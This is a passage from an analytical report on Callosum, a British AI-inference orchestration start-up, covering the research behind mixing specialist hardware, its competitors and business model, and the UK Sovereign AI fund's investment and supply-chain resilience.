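Their argument about random assignment is weaker. They say that if software gives work to agents at random, a uniform group is never the best choice, just as an investor who can't predict returns shouldn't buy only one share. That holds if the uniform group is made up of identical specialists, but not if it is made up of generalists. In the two-point example, random assignment would give the mixed pair of specialists the wrong jobs half the time, and they would then produce almost nothing. Each generalist would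 supply 0.16 in either job, so if each point needed only 0.15, the uniform pair would always succeed.

Specialists are therefore valuable only if the software usually sends them the right work. No outside researchers appear to have published a test of the principle or a response to the paper.

### When working together has a cost

Most of the simulations put no penalty on cooperation. One exception has six agents in two closely linked groups of three, where agents face a larger penalty for working with others unlike themselves. As this penalty rose, the members of each group suddenly became identical, although the two groups still differed. When the penalty was about 100 times higher, all six became identical.

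In the paper's own model, uniform systems do better when the overhead of cooperation between different agents is high enough. The model's units are arbitrary, so finding out whether moving a KV cache between two makers' chips adds too much overhead requires measurements on real hardware.

The model also leaves out the order in which work must be done. Artis and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest dividing a task into stages, each with its own demand. That works in theory, but it ignores the cost of chips that are idle between stages.

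### The hardware lottery

Artis and colleagues apply their principle to chips using the researcher Sara Hooker's idea of the "hardware lottery", in which the available hardware limits which methods can succeed, whatever their other merits. Today's AI chips are mainly built for matrix multiplication, so a method that needs some other operation starts at a disadvantage.

The researchers simulated six agents whose hardware strongly biased them towards particular specialities. With identical hardware, the group scored 0.69. With hardware matched to the ideal specialities, it scored 0.94, close to the 0.99 it reached with no hardware restriction. But when each chip's speciality was off by 3% of the circle, the score fell to 0.81, losing about half the advantage of mixed hardware. A real buyer wouldn't know the ideal specialities in advance.

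A second simulation increased the number of agents. The mixed hardware started at the two peaks of demand, while the uniform hardware started halfway between them. The mixed system was close to its best with four agents and the uniform one needed about 11, after which they performed equally well. According to the paper, these numbers don't correspond to real machines, and the two kinds of system should perform equally well with unlimited resources. Its claim is therefore about efficiency and doesn't rule out very capable uniform systems.

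It is also doubtful that varied tasks require varied chips. The paper's argument works only if different tasks place different demands on the hardware. Writing a poem and checking an invoice are very different tasks, but a language model does both mainly through matrix multiplication. The different needs of prefill and decode are a better reason to mix chips, and they would exist even if every customer had the same task. The paper does count memory use among the ways computing work varies, but a buyer can measure that directly without relying on the paper's principle.

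They see Nvidia's Vera Rubin POD, a system that combines several kinds of AI chip, as validation of their prediction. Nvidia announced it on 16 March, 18 days after the paper was first shared. The product is good evidence that a leading chip maker expects mixed hardware to pay off, but it is weak evidence for the general principle, because the different demands of prefill and decode already gave Nvidia a reason to build it.

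### The bitter lesson

The history of AI is a strong argument for uniform systems. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that learning and search, which improve with more computing power, eventually beat systems that rely on researchers' clever designs. Callosum acknowledges on its home page that scaling up identical chips and architectures "worked remarkably well".

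A fixed rule such as "send zooming to the small model" is the kind of design Sutton warned against. It may save money this year but become pointless once a cheap general model can do the whole task.

Artis and colleagues reply that their principle is compatible with the lesson. They want learning to shape algorithms and hardware together, instead of only setting a model's parameters. This is a fair answer for Callosum's routing software, which could improve as it sees more tasks, but less convincing for hardware, because a company can retrain a model much faster than it can design and manufacture a new chip.

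A single general model can also contain a lot of variety. Bertagnoli cited "mixture of experts" models, which use different groups of parameters for different tokens, as a sign that AI is already becoming more heterogeneous. But one company can train all those experts together and run them on identical chips. Even if variety is as useful as Callosum believes, customers may be able to get much of it from one supplier.

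Combining separate models may still have some benefit. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), a mixed-model team produced more varied ideas across 20 topics than any of the single-model teams, though varied ideas aren't necessarily better or cheaper.

### What the brain can and can't show

Neuroscience gives the founders' brain analogy some support. In *How Heterogeneity Shapes Dynamics and Computation in the Brain*, Dahmen, Hutt and colleagues (2025) point out that no two neurons are identical, even within one cell type, and argue that these differences are useful for computation.

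Similar variation can help artificial networks. In a 2021 study by Dan Goodman's team at Imperial College London, networks with varied artificial neurons learned more reliably, especially on tasks where timing mattered, according to GEN's *Great Minds Real and Virtual May Think Alike* (2021). Accuracy rose by as much as 20%, according to proto.life's *What Do Neurons and Snowflakes Have to Teach Us About AI* (2021). Goodman has since written papers with both of Callosum's founders. His team varied the neurons inside a single network, however, so the study provides little evidence about combining separate models or different makers' chips.

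Other research on the brain fits the founders' argument less well. According to *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, deep structures such as the hypothalamus and brain stem have the greatest variety of neuron types. The cortex and cerebellum have the most neurons but less variety, and the paper proposes that the cortex belongs to the brain's learning system. If so, the brain expanded its capacity to learn partly by making many more cells of relatively few types, which is closer to the big labs' strategy than to Callosum's.

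The brain also has general-purpose regions, known as the multiple-demand system, which take part in many kinds of difficult task. Artis and colleagues reproduced this pattern with one central agent linked to eight others. The central agent became a generalist and the others specialised. An AI system built this way would keep a strong general model at its centre and give narrower jobs to other models, much as Callosum did when it paired GPT-5.2 with Qwen.

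## Who supplies, buys from and competes with Callosum?

Callosum gets computing power from chip makers and cloud companies and uses it to run other businesses' AI. Most of those suppliers also sell directly to the same businesses, so Callosum profits only if it chooses models and chips better than its customers could on their own.

### Who buys from Callosum?

The August press release, which AlbionVC reproduces, lists three groups of customers. The first is companies that use AI and want frontier-level results faster or for less money. The second is cloud providers that own several kinds of chip and need software to share work among them. The third is national computing programmes that don't want to depend on one supplier.

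In February the founders gave Kahn a different list of target customers: companies that build multi-agent systems, and new chip makers that wanted to show what their hardware could do at scale. Callosum now presents chip makers mainly as partners. If any of them also pay for the service, Callosum has a conflict of interest, because it takes money from some of the suppliers it is supposed to choose between. It hasn't published who pays whom.

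Two businesses are publicly known to work with Callosum: Round Treasury, the invoice-processing customer, and Coworker AI, which sells software that gives AI models access to a company's data and applications. Coworker advertises that its OM2 product makes AI 9 times more cost-efficient, or 51 times when combined with model routing. On those figures, routing accounts for a further factor of about 5.7. Coworker is a valuable reference customer if Callosum supplies that routing, but if Coworker built it, one of Callosum's partners can already do part of Callosum's job.

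There is less evidence of sales to the other two groups, cloud providers and national programmes. No cloud provider has publicly said that it pays for Callosum's software, although the software runs on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. DCVC points to the British government's AI hardware plan, which names Callosum, and to a South Korean government initiative built around chips from Rebellions, but neither is a published order. DataCentreNews UK reported after the February round that Callosum was also working on a "sovereign" data centre with a mix of chips. The company has not said who would use it.

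Callosum appears to have announced no new customer, partner or product between September and early December. In August, DCVC expected news of more chip partnerships "shortly".

### How does it make money?

Callosum's home page listed no prices on 3 November, and the company hasn't published its revenue. How it charges is also uncertain, because its description of the product has changed.

In February Akarca described software that would manage work across the cloud services a customer already used. A company can charge a fee for such software while the customer keeps paying its own cloud bills. By August the product was a cloud service with its own APIs, and Cerebras said its computing capacity would be available through them. A company selling such a service normally pays for the computing and charges customers a higher price, so its revenue looks larger but much of it goes to suppliers.

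Suppose a customer pays $100 to have a frontier model do some work, and Callosum can do the same work with $30 of computing. If Callosum charges $60, the customer saves 40% and Callosum keeps $30 to pay its engineers and sales staff. If the frontier model's price then falls to $40, about as large a cut as OpenAI made to Sol between July and September, Callosum has only $10 to divide between its margin and the customer's saving, unless its computing gets cheaper too. It probably would, since Callosum can switch to newer models, but the company doesn't control how fast its computing costs fall.

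### Which partnerships are signed?

Callosum can support a chip without an agreement with its maker. For example, anyone with an AWS account can rent Trainium chips. DCVC says Callosum uses AWS's chips through the cloud but has "direct partnerships" with Cerebras and others. The longer list of "secured partners" given to Lunden includes AWS, so "partners" there covers both kinds of relationship.

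| Company | What it supplies | Published link with Callosum |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebras | AI chips | Joint announcement; capacity available through Callosum's APIs |
| Rebellions | AI chips | Named in the press release; its chief executive has endorsed the partnership |
| Axelera, Tendrils | AI chips | Named in the press release |
| Supermicro | Servers | Named in the press release |
| AWS | Cloud computing, Trainium and Inferentia chips | On Lunden's list; DCVC says Callosum uses the chips through the cloud |
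| Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Furiosa | AI chips | On Lunden's list |
| Normal Computing | Chip technology, not yet on sale | On Lunden's list; early work on integration |
| Oriole Networks, Lumai | Hardware that moves or processes data with light | Callosum is integrating it at a laboratory run by ARIA |

The Cerebras agreement is the firmest, and Pulse 2.0's *Callosum Raises $100 Million Seed Funding To Build Heterogeneous AI Compute Platform* calls it the "flagship". But neither company has published its length, the amount of capacity or the price Callosum pays, so outsiders can't tell whether Callosum gets a discount that its customers couldn't get directly from Cerebras.

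Rebellions has a clear reason to take part. A small chip maker struggles to win customers if they have to rewrite their software first or if its chip has to be good at everything, and Callosum offers a way around both problems. Rebellions' chief executive, Sunghyun Park, told Pulse 2.0 that the arrangement puts its chips alongside other hardware "instead of asking one chip to do every job".

Callosum used SambaNova's chips for the cheapest result in the long-text test, and Kahn lists them among the hardware Callosum's software can use, but the August press release doesn't name SambaNova as a partner.

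### Why no model makers?

None of the partners on Lunden's list develops AI models. Callosum can run most open-weight models without their developers' permission, so a partnership with a developer would mainly bring earlier access or help with tuning.

Private models are a bigger problem. Callosum can send a difficult step to GPT-6 Sol, but without a special agreement it pays the listed price and controls neither the chip nor the cache. Any fee it adds makes that step more expensive than buying it from OpenAI directly, so its savings have to come from the steps it sends elsewhere.

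OpenAI also chooses chips itself. It put GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras hardware, which gave its customers a private model on a specialised chip. Callosum can't create that combination and could at best resell it.

### Who else sells cheaper AI?

The simplest competitors, such as Fugu from the Japanese company Sakana AI, choose between models but not between chips. DigitalOcean, an American cloud company, offers "inference routers" that developers can reach with the same access key as its models, so a customer that already rents its servers can try routing without signing up with another supplier. Callosum has the advantage of also choosing the chip, but most of the savings in its shopping test came from changing the model.

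A few start-ups are closer rivals because they run models on chips from different makers. Gimlet Labs, an American company, also divides agents' work among different types of chips. Modular sells software that lets developers run the same model on Nvidia or AMD GPUs. This removes much of the work of changing hardware, but customers still have to decide which model should do each step.

Nvidia competes through Dynamo, its open-source inference software, which covers part of what Callosum offers. Dynamo can send prefill and decode to different GPUs and protect an agent's cache. Nvidia makes its money from chips, so it can give Dynamo away but has little reason to make it work well on a rival's hardware. Nvidia is also widening its range of chips. According to Peake's *AI Chip Architectures*, it absorbed the team and technology of the chip start-up Groq in a deal worth $20 billion. A customer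 who wants several kinds of chip may soon be able to buy them all from Nvidia.

Cloud companies with their own chips can do the same. Amazon (2026) announced in March that it would combine Trainium for prefill with Cerebras's CS-3 for decode, and sell the combined system only through Bedrock, its service for running AI models. This is the kind of mixed system Callosum recommends, and Callosum supports both chips. AWS customers can use it without knowing which chip does what.

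The largest AI laboratories go further and design the hardware themselves. In June, OpenAI and the chip company Broadcom unveiled Jalapeño, OpenAI's first chip. *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* (Shilov, 2026) reports that they developed it in nine months, though they gave few details. OpenAI's head of hardware, Richard Ho, explains in an interview why controlling more of the hardware could make inference cheaper and faster (Lorica, 2026, *Inside OpenAI's First Chip*). OpenAI knows before anyone else what its next models will need, and a short development time lets it build a chip for them before those models are outdated. Callosum, by contrast, can only work with chips that other companies have finished designing.

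Callosum also has British competitors. Velaura raised $110 million for low-power inference chips, according to The Next Web. Callosum could add those chips to its platform, so Velaura may become a supplier. Doubleword, a more direct rival, runs open-weight models for customers and charges less for work that can wait. It has received computing time from the same government fund that invested in Callosum.

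Doubleword publishes its prices, which makes its claims easier to check. It charges $5,800 to process a billion input tokens and write a billion output tokens with GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model. Doubleword compares this with $24,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol, which scores 47 on the intelligence index Doubleword uses, against 44.8 for GLM-5.3. OpenAI's newer model, GPT-6 Sol, would cost $12,000 for the same number of tokens at its September price, about twice what Doubleword charges for GLM-5.3. Doubleword's customers name the model they want in each request, whereas Callosum offers to choose for them. Callosum's choice has to save customers more than Callosum's fee to beat Doubleword's published price.

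### Is Callosum the next VMware?

Two of Callosum's investors compare it with VMware, the American company that made it easy to run several operating systems on one computer. In the 2000s many companies owned servers that were idle most of the time. As Hogarth explains, VMware sold a layer of software that let several workloads share a machine from any manufacturer, rather than building a better server. Such a layer can be very valuable. Broadcom agreed in 2022 to pay about $61 billion for VMware.

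Callosum resembles VMware in some ways. Much of AI chips' capacity also goes unused, and Callosum doesn't need to guess which hardware maker will win. Hogarth adds that writing software takes less capital than building a chip. He expects cloud providers, AMD, Intel and newer chip makers to support Callosum because they all want customers to depend less on Nvidia.

But VMware had an easier technical job. DCVC's version of the comparison mentions x86, the common design that let the same programs run on Intel and AMD processors, so VMware could move a program from one maker's server to another's without rewriting it. AI chips have no such common design. Someone has to adapt and tune the software for each new chip, and often for each new model on it. That makes Callosum's work more useful to customers but more expensive to maintain, because every chip and model it adds creates more work.

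VMware also mostly helped customers use machines they already owned. Callosum's customers mostly rent computing or buy tokens, so the idle chips belong to Callosum's suppliers. If Amazon finds a way to keep its chips busier, it decides how much of the saving to pass on. Callosum's plans to buy computing and build some hardware infrastructure would give it more control over costs but reduce the capital advantage that Hogarth describes. Once it owned chips, it would also have a reason to send work to them to keep them busy, even when another supplier's were better.

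### Does neutrality protect its profits?

DCVC argues that the big AI and cloud companies can't do this job well because they have an incentive to sell their own models and chips. It says Callosum wants to be the "Switzerland" of the market, a neutral company that all sides can trust. That incentive shows in OpenAI's advice to customers about cheaper models, which leads them from Sol to Luna rather than to Kimi or GLM.

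The large companies are less attached to their own hardware than DCVC suggests. Amazon and AMD both pair their own chips with Cerebras's. Peake notes that Anthropic runs Claude on more than a million Trainium chips and plans to use up to a million of Google's TPUs. OpenAI has arranged to use AMD's GPUs as well as Cerebras's wafers. This supports Callosum's view that one kind of chip isn't enough, but it doesn't make these companies likely customers, because they are large enough to employ their own engineers to manage several kinds.

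The big suppliers have other advantages that neutrality can't overcome. They set the prices that Callosum pays and decide who gets scarce chips or new models first. They can also change the model, the chip and the software connecting them together. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) credits the low cost of its July models to improvements in all the main layers of its system. Callosum can tune an open-weight model for a chip, but it can't make such changes inside a private model.

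Callosum could also lose customers to its partners. If it shows that a customer's work runs best on Cerebras, the customer could sign a contract with Cerebras and stop paying Callosum. This is most likely when the work is steady and the best arrangement rarely changes. Callosum is harder to replace for a customer whose tasks vary or who wants to test every new model and chip, because that customer has to keep choosing which ones to use.

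That gives Callosum its best chance of a lasting profit. Companies such as OpenAI and Amazon can do the work themselves, and small users would save too little to pay for it. This leaves businesses with large AI bills, varied work and no chip specialists. As Callosum serves more of them, it could learn which combinations succeed on which tasks, and competitors would find that record harder to copy than a connection to a chip. Its contracts will partly determine whether it can build that record, since a bank might refuse to let a supplier use its data to improve a service for other banks.

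## Why did the British state invest in Callosum?

The British government gives three reasons for backing AI start-ups such as Callosum: economic growth, keeping successful companies in Britain, and depending less on foreign technology. The third reason fits Callosum best, because its software should make it easier to change suppliers. That mainly helps when one supplier fails or raises its prices, and helps much less if the United States restricts several suppliers at once or if the Taiwanese factories that make most advanced AI chips stop work.

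### How Sovereign AI works

The government set up the Sovereign AI Unit in 2025 within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), according to the OECD's *UK Sovereign AI Unit* (2026). Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, launched its £500 million fund on 16 April 2026. The unit's chair, James Wise, remains a partner at the venture capital firm Balderton, as ITPro's *UK government targets 'sovereign AI' gains* reports. Joséphine Kant was the unit's head of ventures in August.

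Andy Burnham abolished DSIT on his first day as prime minister in July, and Kendall left the government, according to Times Higher Education's *Loss of DSIT opens door to ‘fundamental policy redesign’*. According to the Institute for Government, the Cabinet Office and a new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet are responsible for AI. The Cabinet Office has led the fund's announcements since August, so the fund now appears to answer to it. Kanishka Narayan is still the AI minister and works across the Cabinet Office and the business department.

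On its website, UK Sovereign AI offers to buy shares worth £1 million to £10 million on the same terms as private investors, though the site's search-engine description gives the maximum as £20 million. It also offers things a private investor can't, including up to a million GPU hours on national supercomputers, curated national datasets, and awards and contracts of up to £10 million. The University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund* also lists visa decisions within a working day, ten free visas for researchers, and help finding government customers.

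Some of the money goes on grants. In *UK AI Sovereign Fund Grant* (2026), the US International Trade Administration describes an early round for datasets and automated laboratories, and a possible later programme worth up to $215 million. If the later programme is funded from the original £500 million, grants could take nearly a third of it.

The fund appears not to have published a scoring system for choosing companies, but it lists five priority areas: computing, new AI models, health, scientific discovery, and AI safety. Its description of computing includes the "orchestration layer", which is Callosum's business. Companies also need a link to Britain. The Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing AI chips* (2026) defines this loosely, as having founders, leadership, an operating headquarters or a large proportion of staff in the country.

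### The April announcement

On 16 April the UK Sovereign AI Fund announced that it would buy shares in Callosum and give six other companies computing time. It put the computing time at over 3 million GPU hours, worth an estimated £14 million. The fund said it had looked for work where Britain has an advantage, a shortage of computing holds back progress, and success would matter to the country.

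The six companies were:

- Prima Mente, which builds biological models to study diseases such as Alzheimer's
- Doubleword, which runs open-weight models cheaply
- Cosine, which makes AI systems for defence and regulated industries
- Cursive, which develops agents that learn from use
- Odyssey, which builds models that simulate the world
- Twig Bio, which uses AI to engineer microbes

The fund praised Callosum for "step-function improvements in both performance and cost" but gave no figures. It may have checked the company's tests privately, but its public statement adds no evidence for Callosum's claims.

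Hazell (2026), in *UK Sovereign AI*, reports that Callosum's rival Doubleword runs AI on the Isambard-AI supercomputer at 90–95% lower cost than other leading providers. Isambard-AI's 5,400 Nvidia chips are all of one kind, so the saving, if accurate, doesn't come from mixing chips. Hazell works for the centre that runs the machine and doesn't say whether the figure counts the free computing time.

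### What the fund bought next

By early August the fund had bought shares in five companies, including Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company founded by Google's parent, Alphabet. The table lists Callosum and three later investments.

| Company | Government announcement | Business | Size of the whole round | Company valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Callosum | 16 April | Orchestration software | $100 million, in August | Unpublished |
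| OLIX | 3 August | Inference chips | At least $100 million | Over $1 billion |
| Fractile | 11 November | Inference chips and software | Over £500 million | Over £5 billion |
| Agon | 23 November | Simulated battlefields for testing defence AI | $70 million | $450 million |

The Fractile figures come from the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026). The British Business Bank, a state-owned development bank, invested alongside the fund. The Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund backing British autonomous defence* (2026) covers Agon and reports that the autumn Budget gave Sovereign AI another £140 million and added physical and industrial AI to the areas it can invest in.

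Fractile and OLIX do best if customers prefer their chips to everyone else's, whereas Callosum benefits if no single chip dominates. Backing all three companies is sensible for an investor that wants Britain to have a place in the market in either case. OLIX also plans several chips that each specialise in part of a model's work, so it will need software to coordinate them. But neither OLIX nor Fractile appears on Callosum's published lists of partners.

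### What the AI hardware plan says about Callosum

On 8 June the government published the *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026), which sets out more than £1.1 billion of public and private investment. Five items make up almost all of it:

- £750 million for a national supercomputer that combines several kinds of chip
- up to £150 million from the British Business Bank for a hardware investment fund led by the American firm Playground Global
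- £120 million for developing and testing new hardware
- £80 million for training
- £18 million for research on hardware security

The £500 million Sovereign AI fund is separate from the supercomputer. According to the UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI*, the supercomputer should start work in 2030, and £400 million of its budget will pay for specialised chips. The first £150 million of that is an advance market commitment, a binding promise to buy a product that doesn't exist yet if it meets an agreed specification. This gives a chip start-up a likely customer before the company has anything to sell.

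Callosum appears in a short case study at the end of the plan. The government calls it a "great example" of state support for important AI technology, and says that capital, national computing, technical help and access to talent have sped up the company's growth. It also describes Callosum's expertise as an "enabler" of mixed systems like the planned supercomputer.

The case study praises Callosum but includes no promise of a contract or any of the £1.1 billion. The new machine will need software to assign each job to a chip, and Callosum is an obvious candidate to supply it. The reference to national computing is puzzling, because Callosum wasn't among the six companies that received GPU hours in April.

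### Growth and keeping companies in Britain

The government's growth argument starts with a forecast that the world market for AI chips will reach $1 trillion in the early 2030s. A 5% share would bring Britain $50 billion a year and tens of thousands of well-paid jobs.

That target is very ambitious. At August's exchange rate, $50 billion is about £37 billion. A study the government published with the plan put the entire British semiconductor sector's revenue at £10.6 billion in 2024/25, and at about £17 billion in 2030 if growth is high. The plan puts the whole semiconductor industry at just over $1 trillion in 2030, and AI chips are only one part of that.

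The forecast has little relevance to Callosum because the company doesn't make chips. Britain would benefit from Callosum's salaries, taxes and profits, but none of the government's documents includes an estimate of these.

The second argument is that other countries make the money from British inventions. The fund's website lists AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, among British achievements, but Google has owned DeepMind since 2014. Ministers want the next such company to grow under British ownership, or at least to keep its best jobs in the country.

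Buying shares is a weak way to keep a company in Britain unless the terms include a promise to stay. A minority shareholder can't normally stop a company from moving its headquarters or hiring mostly abroad, and Callosum told Kahn in February that it wanted to expand into the United States. That expansion is compatible with the policy, since a company that sells only in Britain would probably stay small. Computing time and quick visas may do more to keep the engineers in London, because Callosum would lose some of that help if it left.

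### A warning from Washington

The third argument became much more urgent in June. The US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two of its most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic then cut off every customer, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reports that the ban covered citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's foreign staff.

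Hazell calls this "the entire case for sovereign AI in a single event", because British companies had started to build on a model that a foreign government then took away. Anthropic has since released newer versions of Fable, but the order showed that the US government was willing to cut off an ally's businesses from a model without warning.

At a conference that month, Narayan defined sovereignty as having enough leverage to make one's own choices about important technologies. Nobody in the British government proposes to replace every foreign supplier. In *Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness*, Belli (2026) similarly argues that self-sufficiency is impossible for most countries, and that they should ask whether they can switch providers, impose conditions and adapt what they buy.

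Callosum's founders agree. "AI sovereignty isn't about owning a chip fab [factory]," Achterberg said in the press release that AlbionVC reproduces. "It's about never being hostage to one." The release goes further, claiming that if work can move freely between models and chips, "no vendor holds a chokepoint". Following the supply chain from a chip's design to the software that uses it helps test that claim.

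### From chip design to software

**Chip design.** Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Cerebras and Amazon are all American, so the American government could restrict all five. Hogarth counts three complete systems that dominate AI computing, from Nvidia, Google and Huawei, which leaves British buyers with two American options and one Chinese option. American export rules can also cover chips that foreign companies make with American software or equipment.

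Callosum has partners outside the United States, such as Rebellions in South Korea and Axelera in the Netherlands. It could move an open-weight model to their chips if it had already adapted the software and somebody had enough of the chips installed. Neither Callosum nor the government has published a test of such a move, or the amount of non-American computing that would be available in an emergency. Fractile and OLIX may eventually give Britain chip designs of its own.

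**Manufacture.** Most of these designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Cerebras and Amazon, rely on the Taiwanese company TSMC to make their most advanced AI chips. An earthquake or a Chinese blockade could therefore stop new supplies of all these chips at once. "If something happens to TSMC, we are in big trouble," Axelera's Bram Verhoef said at a Dutch event, according to IO+'s *HTC’s AI sovereignty event offers a stack of responsibilities*.

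Designing a chip at home doesn't end dependence on foreign factories. Europe's Rhea1, a processor for the Jupiter supercomputer in Germany, is also made by TSMC, according to Daily Baltic's *Europe’s chip sovereignty claim rests on illusions* (2026). The British plan acknowledges that the most advanced factories are concentrated abroad and that small companies struggle to get access to them. South Korea's Rebellions is an exception because it has used Samsung's factories at home.

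Achterberg is right that owning a factory wouldn't be enough either. The European Union has subsidised 18 semiconductor investments worth €36 billion since 2022. *The EU Chips Act and the Promise of European Semiconductor Sovereignty* (Wuttke, 2026) finds that Europe still depends heavily on others for design, equipment, materials and the final stages of production. A British factory would leave Britain dependent in the same way.

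A factory shutdown would take time to have its full effect, though, because chips already in British data centres would keep running. Callosum's software could be valuable then, if it got more work out of a mixture of old and new chips that nobody could replace. Being able to use different kinds of chip also helps when only one component is scarce. Cerebras's wafers, for example, don't use high-bandwidth memory, so they offer a way round a shortage of it.

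A data centre in Britain is still exposed to American orders if an American company runs it. When Anthropic withdrew its models in June, they also disappeared from the big cloud services, including Amazon's. Callosum's software runs on the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Moving work between them would protect a customer from a technical failure or a price rise, but not from an order covering all three.

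Britain has some alternatives to American cloud services, but their capacity is limited. The state paid for Isambard-AI in Bristol and Zenith in Cambridge, and two British companies, BT and Nscale, are building data centres on BT sites. By June the fund had received over 200 applications for more than 67 million GPU hours, according to UK Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). Isambard-AI's 5,400 chips, running nonstop, could supply only about 47 million hours a year. Even after the government doubled the computing set aside for the fund's companies, little would be left for banks and hospitals that had suddenly lost their American cloud services.

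Callosum could help most with models. In June, a customer that had already tested alternatives could have switched its hardest steps from Anthropic to OpenAI or Google, perhaps within hours. If Washington had banned all the leading American models, the customer could have used open-weight ones, which nobody can switch off remotely once a company has downloaded them and runs them on its own machines.

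The fallback would be good enough for some work. In Callosum's shopping test, two Chinese open-weight models did all the work between them. Results would be worse on work that needs a frontier model, and British customers would depend on Chinese developers to keep publishing improvements. Cosine is training a British model, Lumen Sovereign, with delivery planned for late 2026. It would cover coding, which is one important kind of task.

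A customer that sends all its work through Callosum's interfaces would depend on Callosum itself, which could go bankrupt, raise its prices or accept an offer from an American buyer. Belli says governments should ask whether any "sovereign" project reduces lock-in without creating new vulnerabilities. Callosum would more easily meet that standard if customers could take their settings and test results to a rival, but it hasn't said whether they can.

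The National Security and Investment Act 2021 already lets ministers block takeovers that threaten national security, so the government doesn't need shares in Callosum to do so.

### Why five suppliers can be worth little more than one

A long list of suppliers looks safer than it is when the same event could remove all of them. Suppose each of *n* suppliers has a chance *p* of failing in a given year for its own reasons, and there is also a chance *c* of an event that stops them all. The chance of losing every supplier is:

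*c* + (1 − *c*) × *pⁿ*

If a British customer had five American chip suppliers, each with an independent 10% chance of failing it, the chance of losing all five would be 0.001%. A 2% chance of a US government order cutting off all five would raise that to about 2%, or 2,000 times as much, and adding a sixth American supplier would barely change it.

Adding one supplier that the order couldn't reach would help far more. If that supplier also had a 10% chance of failing, the probability of losing every supplier would fall to 0.2%. These percentages are invented, but the pattern holds for any similar numbers. Callosum's partnerships with Rebellions and Axelera therefore matter more for national resilience than adding another American chip, provided that the two companies' chips are available in large numbers. But if the outside supplier also used TSMC, a shutdown in Taiwan would still stop new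 deliveries from all six.

The press release is therefore right in a narrow sense. Callosum can make customers less dependent on any one vendor, which should at least help them negotiate on price. But governments and the factories that vendors share can also restrict supply, and software can get around those restrictions only if alternative machines already exist.

### Resilience is not the same as leverage

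Some European researchers recommend a different strategy. Bruegel's *Revamping Europe's chips strategy* argues for "indispensability", or being so good at something that other countries can't do without it. A country that others depend on in this way can threaten to retaliate if one of them cuts it off. Encompass' *Chips Act 2.0 and beyond* also argues for indispensability, and notes that the EU wanted to make 20% of the world's most advanced chips by 2030 but currently makes none.

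The British plan also aims to make the country an "indispensable partner", and Narayan said in the OLIX announcement that countries that build chips "will build leverage". Fractile or OLIX might provide some leverage if they succeed. Callosum could make Britain harder to threaten, but it probably wouldn't provide much leverage over other countries, because its purpose is to make every supplier replaceable, and American customers could replace part of its own service with Nvidia's free Dynamo software.

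### Did Callosum need public money?

Private investors had funded Callosum before the state announced its investment, and another private investor, Atomico, led the August round. British AI start-ups raised £6 billion in venture capital in 2025, and more than half that amount in the first three months of 2026, according to Computer Weekly (2026). The fund's original £500 million equals one month of private investment at the 2025 rate.

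The government answers that the money runs out later, when companies try to turn research into large businesses. In its hardware plan, it describes a "valley of death" that is especially deep for hardware because each new version takes years and costs a lot. This is a good argument for backing a chip designer early, but it applies less well to Callosum, which sells software and should need less capital. It also doesn't fit Fractile's latest round well, because even a £20 million cheque would have been less than 4% of the total.

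Defenders can also argue that the state's support attracted other investors. Reports of the $100 million round did appear soon after the fund announced its investment. But Plural had invested before the state did, and demand for cheaper inference was growing anyway. The timing is weak evidence unless an investor says the government's decision changed its mind.

Buying on market terms puts the fund in an awkward position. If its terms really match those of private investors, a promising company could usually get the same money elsewhere, while more generous terms would be a taxpayer subsidy. The fund's best reply is that the taxpayer shares in any profit and that the company also gets help no private investor can offer. The size of the stake has not been published, and MPs have asked about it.

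Critics might still prefer that the state spend the money on improving conditions for all AI companies. The fund opened days after OpenAI paused its Stargate UK data-centre project, and European Business Magazine's *The UK Just Launched a £500m AI Fund* (2026) connects that decision to energy costs and regulation. Callosum can't lower British electricity prices, though it can reduce how much electricity a task uses.

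The state could probably do more for Callosum as a customer than as a shareholder. Private investors had plenty of money, but none could offer a £750 million supercomputer with many kinds of chip. A contract to run part of it would test Callosum's software on real research, and the results could show other governments whether work can move between suppliers when it has to. To be fair to rivals such as Doubleword, the government would need to hold an open competition and keep the officials who judge the bids separate from those who manage its stake in Callosum.

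## What did the public put in, what does it own, and who checks?

The British state supports Callosum in three ways. Sovereign AI is a shareholder, ARIA pays the company a research grant, and Callosum is a partner in a publicly funded laboratory that tests AI hardware. Only the first gives the state a stake in the company, and the government hasn't published what it paid or how many shares it got.

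| Support | Who pays | Amount | What the state gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase of shares | Sovereign AI | Unpublished | A minority stake |
| Research grant | ARIA | "3 million", probably pounds | Research on a mixed-chip cluster |
| Scaling Inference Lab | ARIA and the business department | £70 million for the whole laboratory | Tests of new hardware and software |

### When did the state buy its shares?

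The government announced the investment in April, but it probably received the shares in August. Tech.eu's *Sovereign AI moving at speed “Craig David would blush at”* (2026) reported on 17 April that the fund had invested "an undisclosed amount". In June, Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament that Callosum was one of three direct equity investments the fund had announced, in an answer republished on the website Parallel Parliament. The August press release, however, presented April's announcement as a plan to invest.

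Company records fit the later date. CorpSignals' *Callosum Ltd* shows that the original company dates from November 2024 and that a newer one, Callosum Technologies Ltd, controls it. Investors would normally buy shares in the newer company. CorpSignals' *Callosum Technologies Ltd*, a summary of official records up to May, lists new shares on 23 January and 23 March but none after the April announcement. Both dates are close to the first funding round, which Callosum announced in late February. But companies have a month to report new shares, so the summary could have missed shares issued in late April or May.

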